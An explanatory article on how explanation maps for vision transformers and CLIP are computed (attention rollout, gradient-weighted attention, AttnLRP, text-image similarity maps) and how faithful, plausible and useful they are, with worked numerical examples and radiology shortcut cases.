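# Explanation maps for vision transformers and vision-language models: how reliable they are and whether they help users

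## How vision transformers and CLIP read an image, and what an explanation map claims

An explanation map is a heatmap over an image that is meant to show how much each region mattered to a model's output. Developers, doctors and researchers use these maps on photographs, X-rays and paintings to see what a model responded to. Many of the maps explain vision transformers, which are neural networks that process an image as a set of small squares, or vision-language models, which connect images with text. Researchers developed several of the mapping methods for an older design, the convolutional network, which builds its representation of an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks and found that the methods' rankings on convolutional networks did not reliably hold for transformers.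 Judging a map therefore requires some knowledge of how the model processes an image.

### From pixels to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a vision transformer that cuts an image into square patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers. The model puts these numbers in a row and multiplies the row by a learned matrix to produce a token, the vector that represents the patch inside the transformer. To each token the model adds a position embedding, a learned vector for that place in the grid. At the start of training these embeddings hold no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the model has to learn from data which patches are neighbours.

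Vision transformers use patches to reduce computation. A transformer compares every token with every other token, so treating each of the 50,176 pixels in a photograph of this size as a token would require about 2.5 billion comparisons in a single step. Patches reduce that number to below 39,000, but they also limit resolution. A map with one value per patch has only 196 cells, and it looks smooth on the screen only if software has interpolated between them.

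The model puts one extra token, the class token (CLS), in front of the 196 patch tokens. It doesn't represent any part of the image and starts as the same learned vector for every image. The class token gathers information from the patches as it passes through the model's layers, and a small classifier then predicts the label from the class token alone. Much of the work on explanation maps for vision transformers aims to identify which patches that information came from.

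### Attention, heads and layers

Tokens exchange information through attention. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer around it for machine translation, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues changed as little of that design as they could. The model multiplies each token by three learned matrices, which gives three vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query of one token with the keys of all tokens by taking dot products. The higher the dot product, the more of that other token's value it mixes in. For all tokens at once the calculation is

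Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of the 197 tokens, and d is the length of a key. QKᵀ is a 197 by 197 table of dot products. These tend to grow with d, and Vaswani and colleagues divided them by √d because they suspected that large values leave the softmax with gradients too small to learn from. The softmax takes the exponential of each score in a row and divides it by the sum of the row's exponentials, which gives positive attention weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying the weights by V gives each token a weighted average of the values.

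Each such calculation is called a head. The model runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, then joins their results. The "Base" size of the vision transformer has 12 heads in each of 12 layers, so it produces 144 tables of attention weights for a single image. *ViT-Explainer* (Hernandez, Fernández-Espinosa and colleagues, 2026) presents a web tool that lets users browse the attention by head and layer. The tool divides the image into only nine patches, because the tables for a 14 by 14 grid would be too large to show cell by cell. To make a single attention map for an image, someone has to choose which of these tables to use and how to combine them.

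The heads' joint result does not replace the token. The model adds it to what was there before, and this addition is the residual connection. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer does the following to a token z:

z′ = z + attention output

z″ = z′ + MLP(z′)

The MLP is a small network that processes each token separately. Each token keeps its earlier contents and adds new information through attention, but the attention weights describe only what was added.

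After the first layer, the token at the position of patch 57 already contains information from many other patches. Eleven layers later, it may contain information about half the picture. So even if the class token gives that token a large weight in the last layer, the pixels of patch 57 may not have mattered much.

Vaswani and colleagues mentioned as a side benefit that attention could make models easier to interpret. The weights are appealing because the model already computes them, they lie between 0 and 1, and they refer to places in the image. But not every vision transformer provides them in a convenient form. Some later designs restrict attention to local windows, and others replace the softmax with a formula that needs less computation. Of the seven transformer variants that Nishankar and colleagues tested, only the original design had a single table linking the class token to every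 patch.

### How CLIP connects images and text

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) presented CLIP, a model that, unlike an ordinary classifier, is not limited to a list of classes from its training data. CLIP has an image encoder, which is a vision transformer in some versions and a convolutional network in others, and a text encoder, which is a transformer. Each encoder produces one vector for its whole input, and a learned projection gives both vectors the same number of dimensions so that the model can compare them.

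The comparison uses cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million images with their accompanying texts from the internet and trained CLIP on batches of 32,768 pairs. Pairing every image in a batch with every text gives about a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are real pairs. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lowers it for all the others. For each image, the model scales the similarities to all the texts by a learned factor (the temperature) and turns them into probabilities with a softmax. The training loss is high when the right text gets a low probability. The model does the same calculation from each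 text to all the images.

This is enough to classify images without training for the task. To tell dogs from cats, a user writes "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", has CLIP encode both texts and the image, and picks the text with the higher similarity to the image. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best version of CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. A class name alone can be ambiguous, as "crane" may mean a bird or a machine, and putting the names into the phrase "a photo of a" raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Results were much weaker on satellite images, on counting objects and on finding tumours in lymph node tissue. CLIP can also be used for search. A library encodes its whole collection once, encodes each query as it comes in, and sorts the pictures by cosine similarity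 to the query.

CLIP's training compares a whole image with a whole text, but a text-image similarity map compares the vector of each patch with the text. No term in the training loss rewards the model for getting these patch comparisons right.

Multimodal language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, often build on such an encoder. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes one, LLaVA, which uses a learned matrix to give CLIP's patch vectors the same length as word vectors. In the version that *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) examines, 576 image tokens precede the user's text tokens, and the language model generates its answer from the combined sequence.

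### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

A heatmap assigns a number to each region of an image. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats such numbers as claims about what was relevant to the model's decision. These claims can be tested, but they rest on the assumption, which the paper states without endorsing, that different parts of the input contribute independently. This assumption fails if, for example, a model answers "tennis" only when it detects both a racket and a ball. Hiding either one removes the answer, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them. It is also often unclear which question a map is supposed to answer. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) finds no consensus on this and criticises the usual scores for neglecting contrastive questions, such as why the model answered "dog"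 and not "wolf".

Three properties of a map are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how well the map reflects what the model's output depended on. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, defines a faithful map strictly, as one that marks all regions that substantially influence the output and no others. Plausibility is how right the map looks to people, regardless of what the model did. A map is useful if people do measurably better with it than without it.

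Jacovi and Goldberg argue that nobody can tell whether a map is faithful by looking at it, since a person who already knew what the model relied on would not need the map. Outlines drawn by experts cannot establish faithfulness either, because they show what the model should have used. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every map to lose some information about the model, so they prefer to judge faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes-or-no question.

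A well-documented case from radiology shows how much faithfulness and plausibility can differ. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show a drain, and a model can learn to detect the drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect with the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). The AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall AUC of 0.87 hid the model's weakness on untreated patients, who are in the most danger.

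Newer models still have this problem. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, skewed their training data so that drain and disease usually went together. A conventional network had an AUC of 0.995 on test images where the two agreed and 0.23 where they did not, which is far worse than guessing. Classifiers built on large pretrained image encoders did better overall but still relied on the drain.

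Suppose such a model has two explanation maps. The first highlights the tube. It is faithful to the model, but it looks wrong to a radiologist because a tube is not a sign of a collapsed lung. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (Wollek, Graf and colleagues, 2023) found some maps of this kind for a vision transformer. The second map highlights the collapsed part of the lung. It looks right but does not show what the model relied on, so a doctor who believes it will trust the model with the patients it tends to miss.

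Real models are less clear-cut than this. Kina and Petersen raised the 0.23 to 0.73 just by recalibrating the scores separately for images with and without a drain, so the scores must have contained some information about the disease itself. A faithful map of that network would probably be bright on the drain and fainter on the lung.

A model can also be trained to produce the misleading kind of map. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added cues that gave away the class, such as a coloured square in the corner. They then trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer, in some runs with an extra penalty for maps that strayed from the clothing. On average, the penalties moved up to 14 percentage points more of the maps' weight onto the clothing, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points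 once the cue had stopped predicting the class. Showing the model the clothing with everything else masked out raised accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points on average. Faithfulness scores were not reliably higher for better-looking maps or more robust models.

A good model can still have an odd-looking explanation map. *GLIMPSE* (2025) describes a model that answered a question correctly from the surface and lines of a sports court. People had looked at the players instead, but the court was also good evidence for the answer.

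Usefulness can vary independently of the other two properties. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to reject answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the system reached its answers. A faithful map, on the other hand, may not change people's decisions at all.

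### Who uses the maps

Which of these properties matters most depends on the user. Developers searching for bias need faithfulness, and a map that looks wrong may reveal the bias they are looking for. They can also find bias without a map. In the study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a radiologist discovered the drain problem by reviewing the model's mistakes, so a map has to be compared with that kind of review rather than with doing nothing.

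A doctor checking a model's suggestion has one patient and little time. Wollek and colleagues point out that radiologists can confirm or reject a finding most easily when they know where it should be. A map therefore has to show the right place when the model is correct. When the model is wrong, the map has to show that the suggestion rests on poor evidence, so that the doctor can confidently dismiss it. A method that always highlighted anatomy would not reveal that poor evidence.

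People who search image collections, by contrast, need a map that depends on the words of the query. Someone who types "dragon" into a museum's catalogue wants to know whether a painting came up because of the dragon or because of something else in the scene. Searchers also look for more than named objects. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) tests seven mapping methods on CLIP. It cautions that scores for a fixed set of classes cannot capture everything art historians want to know, so it also studies how people understand the maps.

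## Maps built from attention weights

The simplest attention map uses the class token's row of attention weights in the last layer, which has one weight for each of the 197 tokens. To draw the map, a user averages these weights over the heads, drops the class token's weight for itself and arranges the other 196 in the 14 by 14 grid. *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (Brocki, Binda and Chung, 2023) defines "attention map" this way.

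Much of the appeal of attention maps comes from DINO, a method for training vision transformers on unlabeled images. In a DINO model, the map often separates the main object cleanly from its background, and individual attention heads pick out different parts of the scene. But the attention weights do not depend on any classifier added to the trained model. If a user replaces a bird classifier with one that sorts photographs by time of day, each photograph's attention map stays the same.

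The map also relies on each token in the last layer still representing its own patch, although by then the tokens have exchanged information many times. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how much this matters in a small six-layer language model trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" marker, ranked the words by how much this changed the probability of the right answer, and compared that ranking with the ranking by attention. The rank correlation, where 1 would mean the same order, was 0.69 in the first layer, between −0.11 and 0.20 in layers two to five, and 0.29 in the last layer. In their examples, the weights above the third layer were almost uniform, perhaps because all the tokens carried similar information by then.

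### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed to trace the weights back to the input. If one ignores the value matrices and the MLPs, a layer with attention table A and its residual connection turns the tokens z into z + Az, or (A + I)z. Here I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and represents each token keeping itself. Each row of A + I adds up to 2, so halving it gives shares that add up to 1. Attention rollout multiplies these halved tables from the first layer to the last:

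R_L = ½(A_L + I)R_{L−1}, starting from R_0 = I

A_L is the attention table of layer L, averaged over the heads. The map is the class token's row in the final R. Each entry in that row is a sum over every possible path from a patch to the class token, and each path contributes the product of the shares along it.

A model with two layers, a class token and two patches, P1 and P2, is small enough to work through by hand. Let the first layer have these shares after the ½(A + I) step:

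| Receiving token | from CLS | from P1 | from P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| P1 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| P2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

In the second layer, the class token's row is [0.6, 0.1, 0.3]. Multiplying this row by the table gives

CLS: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.38

P1: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.285

P2: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.335

P2 ranks above P1. Most of P2's score, 0.27, comes from a single path in which P2 keeps its own content in the first layer and the class token attends to P2 in the second. The class token's own score of 0.38 does not appear on the map because the token does not correspond to any part of the image.

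If P2's value vectors are zero in both layers and the attention weights stay the same, none of P2's content reaches the class token. The rollout result is still [0.38, 0.285, 0.335], with P2 as the brightest patch, because the formula does not use the value vectors. The same problem can arise in less extreme cases, when a value vector is short or points in a direction that does not affect the classifier's output.

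Rollout improved on raw attention in the verb experiment, where the correlation for the last layer rose from 0.29 to 0.71. Abnar and Zuidema also compared the weights with gradients on a second language model, which judged the sentiment of film reviews. There the correlation was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. They warned that rollout makes many simplifying assumptions. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) similarly uses words such as "influence" only for what the rollout matrices encode, not for how the tokens inside the model actually change.

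Abnar and Zuidema also tried an alternative, attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest flow that can pass between a patch and the class token. In the last layer, it agreed with the word-removal test about as well as rollout did, and in some middle layers it agreed better. The computation it requires grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, which is a serious obstacle for images.

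### Why the weights are not enough

Maps built from attention weights leave out other parts of the model's computation, as the zero-value example shows. The weights are computed from queries and keys alone, and Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, call it "myopic" to reduce an attention head to them. The maps also omit the MLPs, or feed-forward layers. These move no information between patches, but they can amplify a faint trace of a tumour or suppress a strong signal from the background, and rollout accounts for neither effect.

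The factor of one half causes a different error. It is correct only if every token keeps half of its earlier contents in every layer, but the attention output may be much smaller or much larger than the token to which the model adds it. Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, therefore estimate the split separately for each layer and image. They multiply the layer's activations by their gradients, do the same for the activations that entered the layer, and divide the credit between the attention path and the residual path in proportion to the two totals.

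Plain rollout also gives the same map for every class. If a photograph shows a dog and a cat, the maps for "dog" and "cat" are identical because the formula does not use the model's output. For the same reason, the map cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Chefer and colleagues point out that two contributions that should cancel out can instead add up to a high score.

Averaging over heads blurs the map further. Suppose one of 12 heads gives a patch a weight of 0.6 and the other 11 give it 0.005 each, roughly what every patch would get if attention were spread evenly. The average is 0.055. Another patch that gets 0.06 from all 12 heads will outrank it, even if the first head alone determines the class. *GMAR* (2025) keeps the rollout formula but weights each head by the size of its gradients. On a large vision transformer, this beat plain rollout on all four automatic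 scores in the paper. Buratti and colleagues combine the gradients with the Gini coefficient, which is high for a head that concentrates its attention on a few patches. A concentrated head is not necessarily important, and in their tests the combination worked better than either signal alone.

### Weighting attention by its effect on the answer

Gradients can repair several of these faults together. The gradient of an output with respect to a number inside the model is the rate at which the output changes when that number changes slightly. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, multiply every attention weight by the gradient of the chosen class score with respect to that weight. They set negative products to zero and average what remains over the heads:

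Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplying two tables entry by entry, and the plus sign for keeping only the positive part. The relevance table R starts as the identity matrix, and each layer updates it:

R ← R + Ā·R

The map is again the class token's row. The update has the same form as rollout without the halving, so credit still passes through chains of attention links. But each link counts only to the extent that it raised the chosen class's score.

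Suppose a patch has an attention weight of 0.3 in some head. If the gradient of the "dog" score with respect to that weight is 2, the entry for "dog" is 0.6. If the gradient of the "cat" score is −1, the product is −0.3, which is set to zero, so the weight contributes to the "dog" map but not to the "cat" map.

The method also handles the patch with zero values correctly. The gradient with respect to the weight from P2 to the class token is the dot product of P2's value vector with the gradient at the class token's attention output. When the value vector is zero, the gradient is zero too, and P2 disappears from the map. The gradients also account for the MLPs indirectly, because they pass back through all the later layers. But the update still assumes that information flows from one layer to the next in proportion to the weighted attention.

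The 2020 version of the method was more elaborate. It used a relevance score from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) where the later formula uses the attention weight. LRP starts from the output and divides the credit for it backwards, layer by layer. Residual connections make this unstable. If a token's earlier content is 1,001 and the attention output is −1,000, their sum is 1, and LRP may assign them relevances of 1,001 and −1,000. These add up to the right total, but they would be so large that they hid everything else on the map. Chefer and colleagues added a normalization step to limit such values. As *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) notes, the method requires access to the model's internals and careful tracking of relevance through every component. The 2021 version also needs access, but it is easier to implement because it uses only the attention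 weights and their gradients.

Both versions discard negative products, so neither can show evidence against a class. If a model scored a photograph lower for "wolf" because the animal wears a collar, the "wolf" map would be dark at the collar, just as it would be at a patch of empty wall. A gradient also measures only the effect of a small change in an attention weight, which may differ considerably from the effect of removing the patch.

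### Passing relevance backwards through attention

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) adds rules to LRP for the parts of a transformer that earlier versions handled badly. The rules start from the principle of conservation. If the model's score for "dog" is 8, the relevance in each layer should also add up to 8, so a patch's value on the map is part of the score. In an ordinary linear layer, two inputs that contribute 6 and 2 to a sum of 8 receive relevance of 6 and 2. An input that lowers the sum receives negative relevance, so evidence against "dog" stays visible.

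Attention is harder because it multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the image. AttnLRP first divides the relevance of an attention output among the weight-value products that make it up, in proportion to their size, and then splits each product's share equally between its weight and its value.

The relevance of the weights then has to pass through the softmax. Let x_i be the score that goes into the softmax for token i, s_i the weight that comes out and R_i the relevance of that weight. The score receives

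x_i(R_i − s_i ΣR_j)

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the row. The subtraction reflects the competition within a softmax, where one token can gain weight only if others lose it. P2 shows the effect. In the second layer of the example, the share of 0.3 from the class token to P2 corresponds to an attention weight of 0.6 before the halving. P2's value vector is zero, so that weight has no relevance. But if the relevances in the row add up to 0.5, P2's score receives x(0 − 0.6 × 0.5), or −0.3x. None of P2's content reached the class token, but P2 took up weight that would otherwise have gone to other tokens, and AttnLRP can register this. The gradient-weighted method can't, because it takes gradients with respect to the weights after the softmax and so treats them as if each could change on its own.

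Conservation of relevance has limits here as well. A softmax with only zeros as input still returns equal weights, so part of its output does not come from the input. Achtibat and colleagues assign that part to a bias term, and they report that most earlier rules, which forced the relevance to balance exactly, can become numerically unstable. In the normalization layers, the most obvious rule would have assigned about 99% of the relevance to the bias, so they chose a different reference point that lets the relevance pass through unchanged.

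Relevance maps are much noisier for vision transformers than for language models. To reduce the noise, Achtibat and colleagues used the γ-rule, an existing LRP variant for linear layers that favours positive contributions. On a test that removes patches in order of importance, AttnLRP scored 6.19 on a Base-size vision transformer, against 2.60 for gradient-weighted rollout. An older LRP method that sends no relevance through the softmax scored 2.53 without the γ-rule and 6.06 with it, so nearly all of the improvement on this model came from the noise reduction rather than the new attention rules. The result also depends on choosing γ well, which Achtibat and colleagues list as an open problem.

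### Background patches that store global information

All these methods assign a token's relevance to the location of its patch, which is misleading if the token no longer describes that patch. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found such tokens in several widely used models, as reported in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*. The models' attention maps had isolated bright spots in plain background, such as empty sky. The tokens at these spots had a norm, or vector length, roughly ten times that of the others. They made up 2.37% of all patch tokens in the largest version of DINOv2, the successor to DINO.

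Darcet and colleagues then tested what these tokens contained. Simple linear models trained to recover a patch's position from its token were 41.7% accurate for normal tokens but 22.8% accurate for outliers. The patch's pixels were also harder to recover from outliers. However, the outliers held much more information about the whole image. A linear classifier given one randomly chosen normal token per image identified the type of aircraft in 17.1% of cases. With one outlier token it reached 79.1%, not far below the 87.3% it reached with the class token. On a dataset of cars, accuracy was 10.8% with a normal token and 85.2% with an outlier.

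The outliers appeared at patches that closely resembled their neighbours. Darcet and colleagues inferred that the model learns which patches add little information, discards their content and uses their tokens to store and process information about the whole image. In DINOv2, the outliers emerged around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of the training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. Size is not the whole cause, because outliers also appeared in Base-size models that other researchers had trained with labels or text, including OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. The original DINO had none. Darcet and colleagues could not fully determine which aspects of training produce the outliers.

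As a result, a last-layer attention map can highlight a patch of sky for reasons unrelated to the sky. The map correctly shows that the class token attended to that patch's token, but the token may have held information about the aeroplane. Rollout can trace some of this information back to the patches it came from, but its identity term also keeps crediting the sky patch for content that the model has discarded. Multiplying by the gradient does not remove the problem, because the gradient at that token will also be large if the stored information helped the model recognize an aeroplane.

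As a remedy, Darcet and colleagues trained models with extra tokens, called registers, where the model could store this information instead. Registers start as learned vectors, like the class token, and the model discards them at the end. One register was enough to remove the visible spots, and the main experiments used four. Adding registers hardly changed ImageNet accuracy. On one standard collection of photographs, the score of a method that finds objects from the model's patch features rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 but fell from 38.8 to 37.1 with OpenCLIP.

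Registers make maps cleaner, but not necessarily more complete. A register has no position in the image, so the heatmap omits any attention that the class token gives to it. To judge how complete the map is, a user needs to know how much of the class token's attention went to the patches.

Later researchers looked for ways to avoid the retraining. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) finds the neurons that create the high-norm tokens in an already trained model and edits their activations, which removes the outliers at their source. It also links these tokens to "attention sinks" in language models, which are tokens that draw an excessive share of attention. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) re-examines the need for registers across different architectures. It counts the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model as outliers, whereas Darcet and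 colleagues chose a fixed cutoff by eye. Under this rule every model has outliers, even those with clean maps, so the paper plots the similarities of outliers and other tokens separately to see whether the two groups behave differently.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Language researchers had argued about attention maps before vision transformers existed. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied text classifiers that used a single attention layer to combine the words just before the output. They found that the attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance. Shuffling the weights often left the prediction almost unchanged, and they could construct very different weights that led to nearly the same prediction. They argued that if several sets of weights fit one answer equally well, no single set can be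 called the reason for it.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace had constructed their alternative weights separately for each text while leaving the rest of the model fixed, so the weights did not belong to any trained model. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that on some of the datasets a model with equal weights for all words did about as well as one with learned weights, so shuffling the weights there could prove little. When they built the learned weights into a simpler network that saw each word without its context, that network did better than with the constructed alternatives, so the learned weights did contain information about which words mattered. They added that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one expects of an explanation, since an account of how a model could have reached its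 answer may be reasonable even if other accounts fit as well.

The two papers tested something close to a last-layer attention map. The many layers of a vision transformer weaken the case for such a map, because the tokens have mixed more by the last layer. The shuffling argument, however, may be weaker for images. If 40 patches show the same dog, attention weight can move from one to another with little effect on the model's answer, and a map that highlights the dog could still be correct. The zero-value example is a separate objection that does not depend on shuffling, because the information that reaches the class token can change while the weights stay exactly the same.

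Attention weights still contain some information about what the output depended on. In the patch-removal test by Achtibat and colleagues, plain rollout scored 1.31, against 0.01 for a random order. Two groups of researchers have tried to make better use of this information.

Brocki and colleagues kept the last-layer map but made it depend on the class. For each token T_i that enters the last attention layer, they multiply every component by the gradient of the class score f_c with respect to that component, and add up the products:

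S_{i,c} = Σ_j T_ij · ∂f_c/∂T_ij

In the last layer a patch can influence the class token only through attention, so a patch whose weight is near zero in every head also scores near zero. The gradient adds information about how the patch's content affects the class, which the weights lack. Scores can be negative, so for a photograph of a dog and a cat, the dog can appear as evidence against "cat". The method also works without a classifier. A user can average the model's vectors for, say, ten pictures of dogs and ask which patches make a new image similar to that average. In the paper's tests these maps scored better than seven alternatives, including the gradient-weighted maps of Chefer and colleagues, on faithfulness, compactness and sensitivity to the class.

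Brocki and colleagues say that their maps explain only the last block and the classifier. This restriction probably helps the maps look clean, since tokens late in the model represent whole objects, but it doesn't solve the mixing problem.

Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) refine attention rollout in *There is More to Attention*. They roll out each head separately, so that averaging can't dilute a strong one. In each head's result, they set a value to 1 if it exceeds the mean by a chosen number of standard deviations, and to 0 otherwise. They then add the heads together, weighting each by its highest value. A class-specific version multiplies the attention by its gradients before the rollout.

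On photographs of Mexican buildings, the class-specific version was at least competitive with AttnLRP and the 2020 method of Chefer and colleagues. For instance, it had the best average on a deletion test, though scores varied much more between images than between methods. Its maps also came closest to where people had looked while identifying a building's style, which is evidence that the maps are plausible but not that they are faithful to the model.

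A weakness of the procedure is that head 3 in one layer has no special connection to head 3 in the next, because the model combines the heads' results after each layer. Abnar and Zuidema had already noted that following a single head requires accounting for this mixing. The filtered maps may succeed mainly because the threshold removes the diffuse background that makes rollout hard to read. That would be useful in practice, but it would not mean that the method had found the paths the information took.

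### Models without a class token

Rollout ends by reading the class token's row, so it is undefined for the many newer vision transformers that have no class token. Swin, one of the best known, classifies images using the average of the final tokens instead. It divides the image into windows and computes attention only within each window, then shifts the windows so that information can cross their borders.

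A user could average the rows of all the final tokens instead, but Swin also merges neighbouring tokens between stages, ending with a 7 by 7 grid. The attention tables therefore differ in size from stage to stage, and the user must decide how to divide a merged token's credit among its parts before multiplying them. The Pyramid Vision Transformer reduces the number of keys and values to save computation, so its attention tables aren't square and the user can't even add the identity matrix to them. EfficientViT uses linear attention, which doesn't form a table of softmax weights between tokens.

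For these reasons, Nishankar and colleagues reported rollout only for the original vision transformer. They also reported AttnLRP only for that model, although the obstacle there is less fundamental. Relevance propagation does not need a class token, but the published software has no specific rules for windowed or linear attention and applies generic ones instead. Testing with those rules would have evaluated a different method from the one Achtibat and colleagues proposed. Someone who wants a map of a model with windowed or linear attention can still use methods that do not need attention tables, such as covering parts of the image and recording how much the model's score falls.

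## Maps built from text-image similarity

A text-image similarity map only compares each image patch's vector with a text's vector, so it doesn't need attention weights or gradients. *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed such maps as a natural way to explain CLIP's predictions.

With 16-pixel patches, the image encoder ends with a class token and 196 patch tokens. CLIP normally ignores the patch tokens at this point and multiplies only the class token by its learned projection matrix W. To make the map, the user multiplies every patch token p_i by the same matrix and takes the cosine similarity with the text vector t:

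m_i = cos(Wp_i, t)

The user then arranges the 196 similarities in the 14 by 14 grid, enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph, and rescales the values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1:

m′_i = (m_i − min m) / (max m − min m)

Similarity maps take little compute because one pass through the image encoder is enough for any number of texts, whereas a gradient method needs a backward pass for each text.

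### What rescaling removes

Suppose four patches have similarities of 0.20, 0.21, 0.22 and 0.23 to the text "dog". Rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 gives 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. A difference of 0.03 then spans the whole colour scale, although the patches are almost equally similar to the text.

Suppose also that the photograph shows no elephant, and the same patches have similarities of 0.150, 0.152, 0.154 and 0.156 to "elephant". Rescaling again gives 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. The two maps are identical, so a viewer cannot tell that the highest "elephant" similarity is lower than the lowest "dog" similarity. Every prompt produces a bright spot unless all the similarities are equal.

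Putting both prompts on one scale, from 0.150 to 0.230, would help in this example. The brightest "elephant" patch would then have a value of 0.075 and the dimmest "dog" patch 0.625. Printing the lowest and highest similarity beside each map would also work.

Rescaling also affects evaluation. Researchers often turn a map into an outline by keeping everything above a threshold, and a rescaled map always has something above it. Li and colleagues scored their maps only for categories present in the image, so a method could do well on their benchmarks and still highlight part of the image for an absent object. Checking for this error requires prompts that name objects not in the image.

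### Patch vectors that CLIP's training ignores

A more basic problem is that the patch vectors may not be comparable with the text at all. In the last layer, the class token gathers information from the patch tokens that enter the layer, but the patch tokens that leave it have no further role. Replacing all 196 of them with random numbers would not change the matching score. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Grad-ECLIP* that CLIP's training does not use these final patch tokens.

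The gradient of the score with respect to these tokens is therefore zero, so Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *gScoreCAM*, had to take patch vectors from the second-to-last layer when they applied gradient methods to CLIP's vision transformer.

The final vector for a patch of fur may well end up close to the vector for the text "dog", because patch vectors pass through the same matrices as the class token and the residual connection preserves part of their earlier contents. But any such match is a by-product of training. CLIP's answer did not depend on the numbers in the basic map, even though both come from the same earlier layers.

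### Bright backgrounds and scattered spots

When Li and colleagues drew these maps in 2022, the background was often brighter than the object. They called this "opposite visualization" and measured it with score contrast, the average brightness of the rescaled map inside the object's outline minus the average outside it. A value of 100 would mean the object is fully bright and everything else is dark, and a negative value means the background is brighter.

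They tested five of OpenAI's original CLIP encoders, two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and ResNet-101) and three vision transformers, on three sets of photographs with outlined objects. The average contrast was between −19 and −24 for every encoder. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extended the measurements to four sets of photographs. All 20 combinations of encoder and dataset had a negative contrast, from −9.9 to −27.9, so the problem isn't specific to transformers.

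Intersection over union (IoU), a more common score, is less informative here. It divides the area shared by the map and the outline by the total area they cover. In the 2022 paper, Li and colleagues chose the best threshold for each image, and the average IoU on the PASCAL VOC photographs was between 17.3% and 18.0% for all five encoders. With an inverted map, the best threshold is often so low that it selects nearly the whole picture, so these figures may mostly reflect how much of a typical photograph the objects fill.

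The second fault is noise, which appears as scattered spots in places unrelated to the text. In the 2023 paper, Li and colleagues compared the maps for real labels with the map for an empty string and found them very similar, including the spots. Much of a map for "dog" would then also appear on a map for no text, which is probably one source of the bright spots for absent objects. The high-norm background tokens that Darcet and colleagues found in OpenCLIP may also produce some of these spots.

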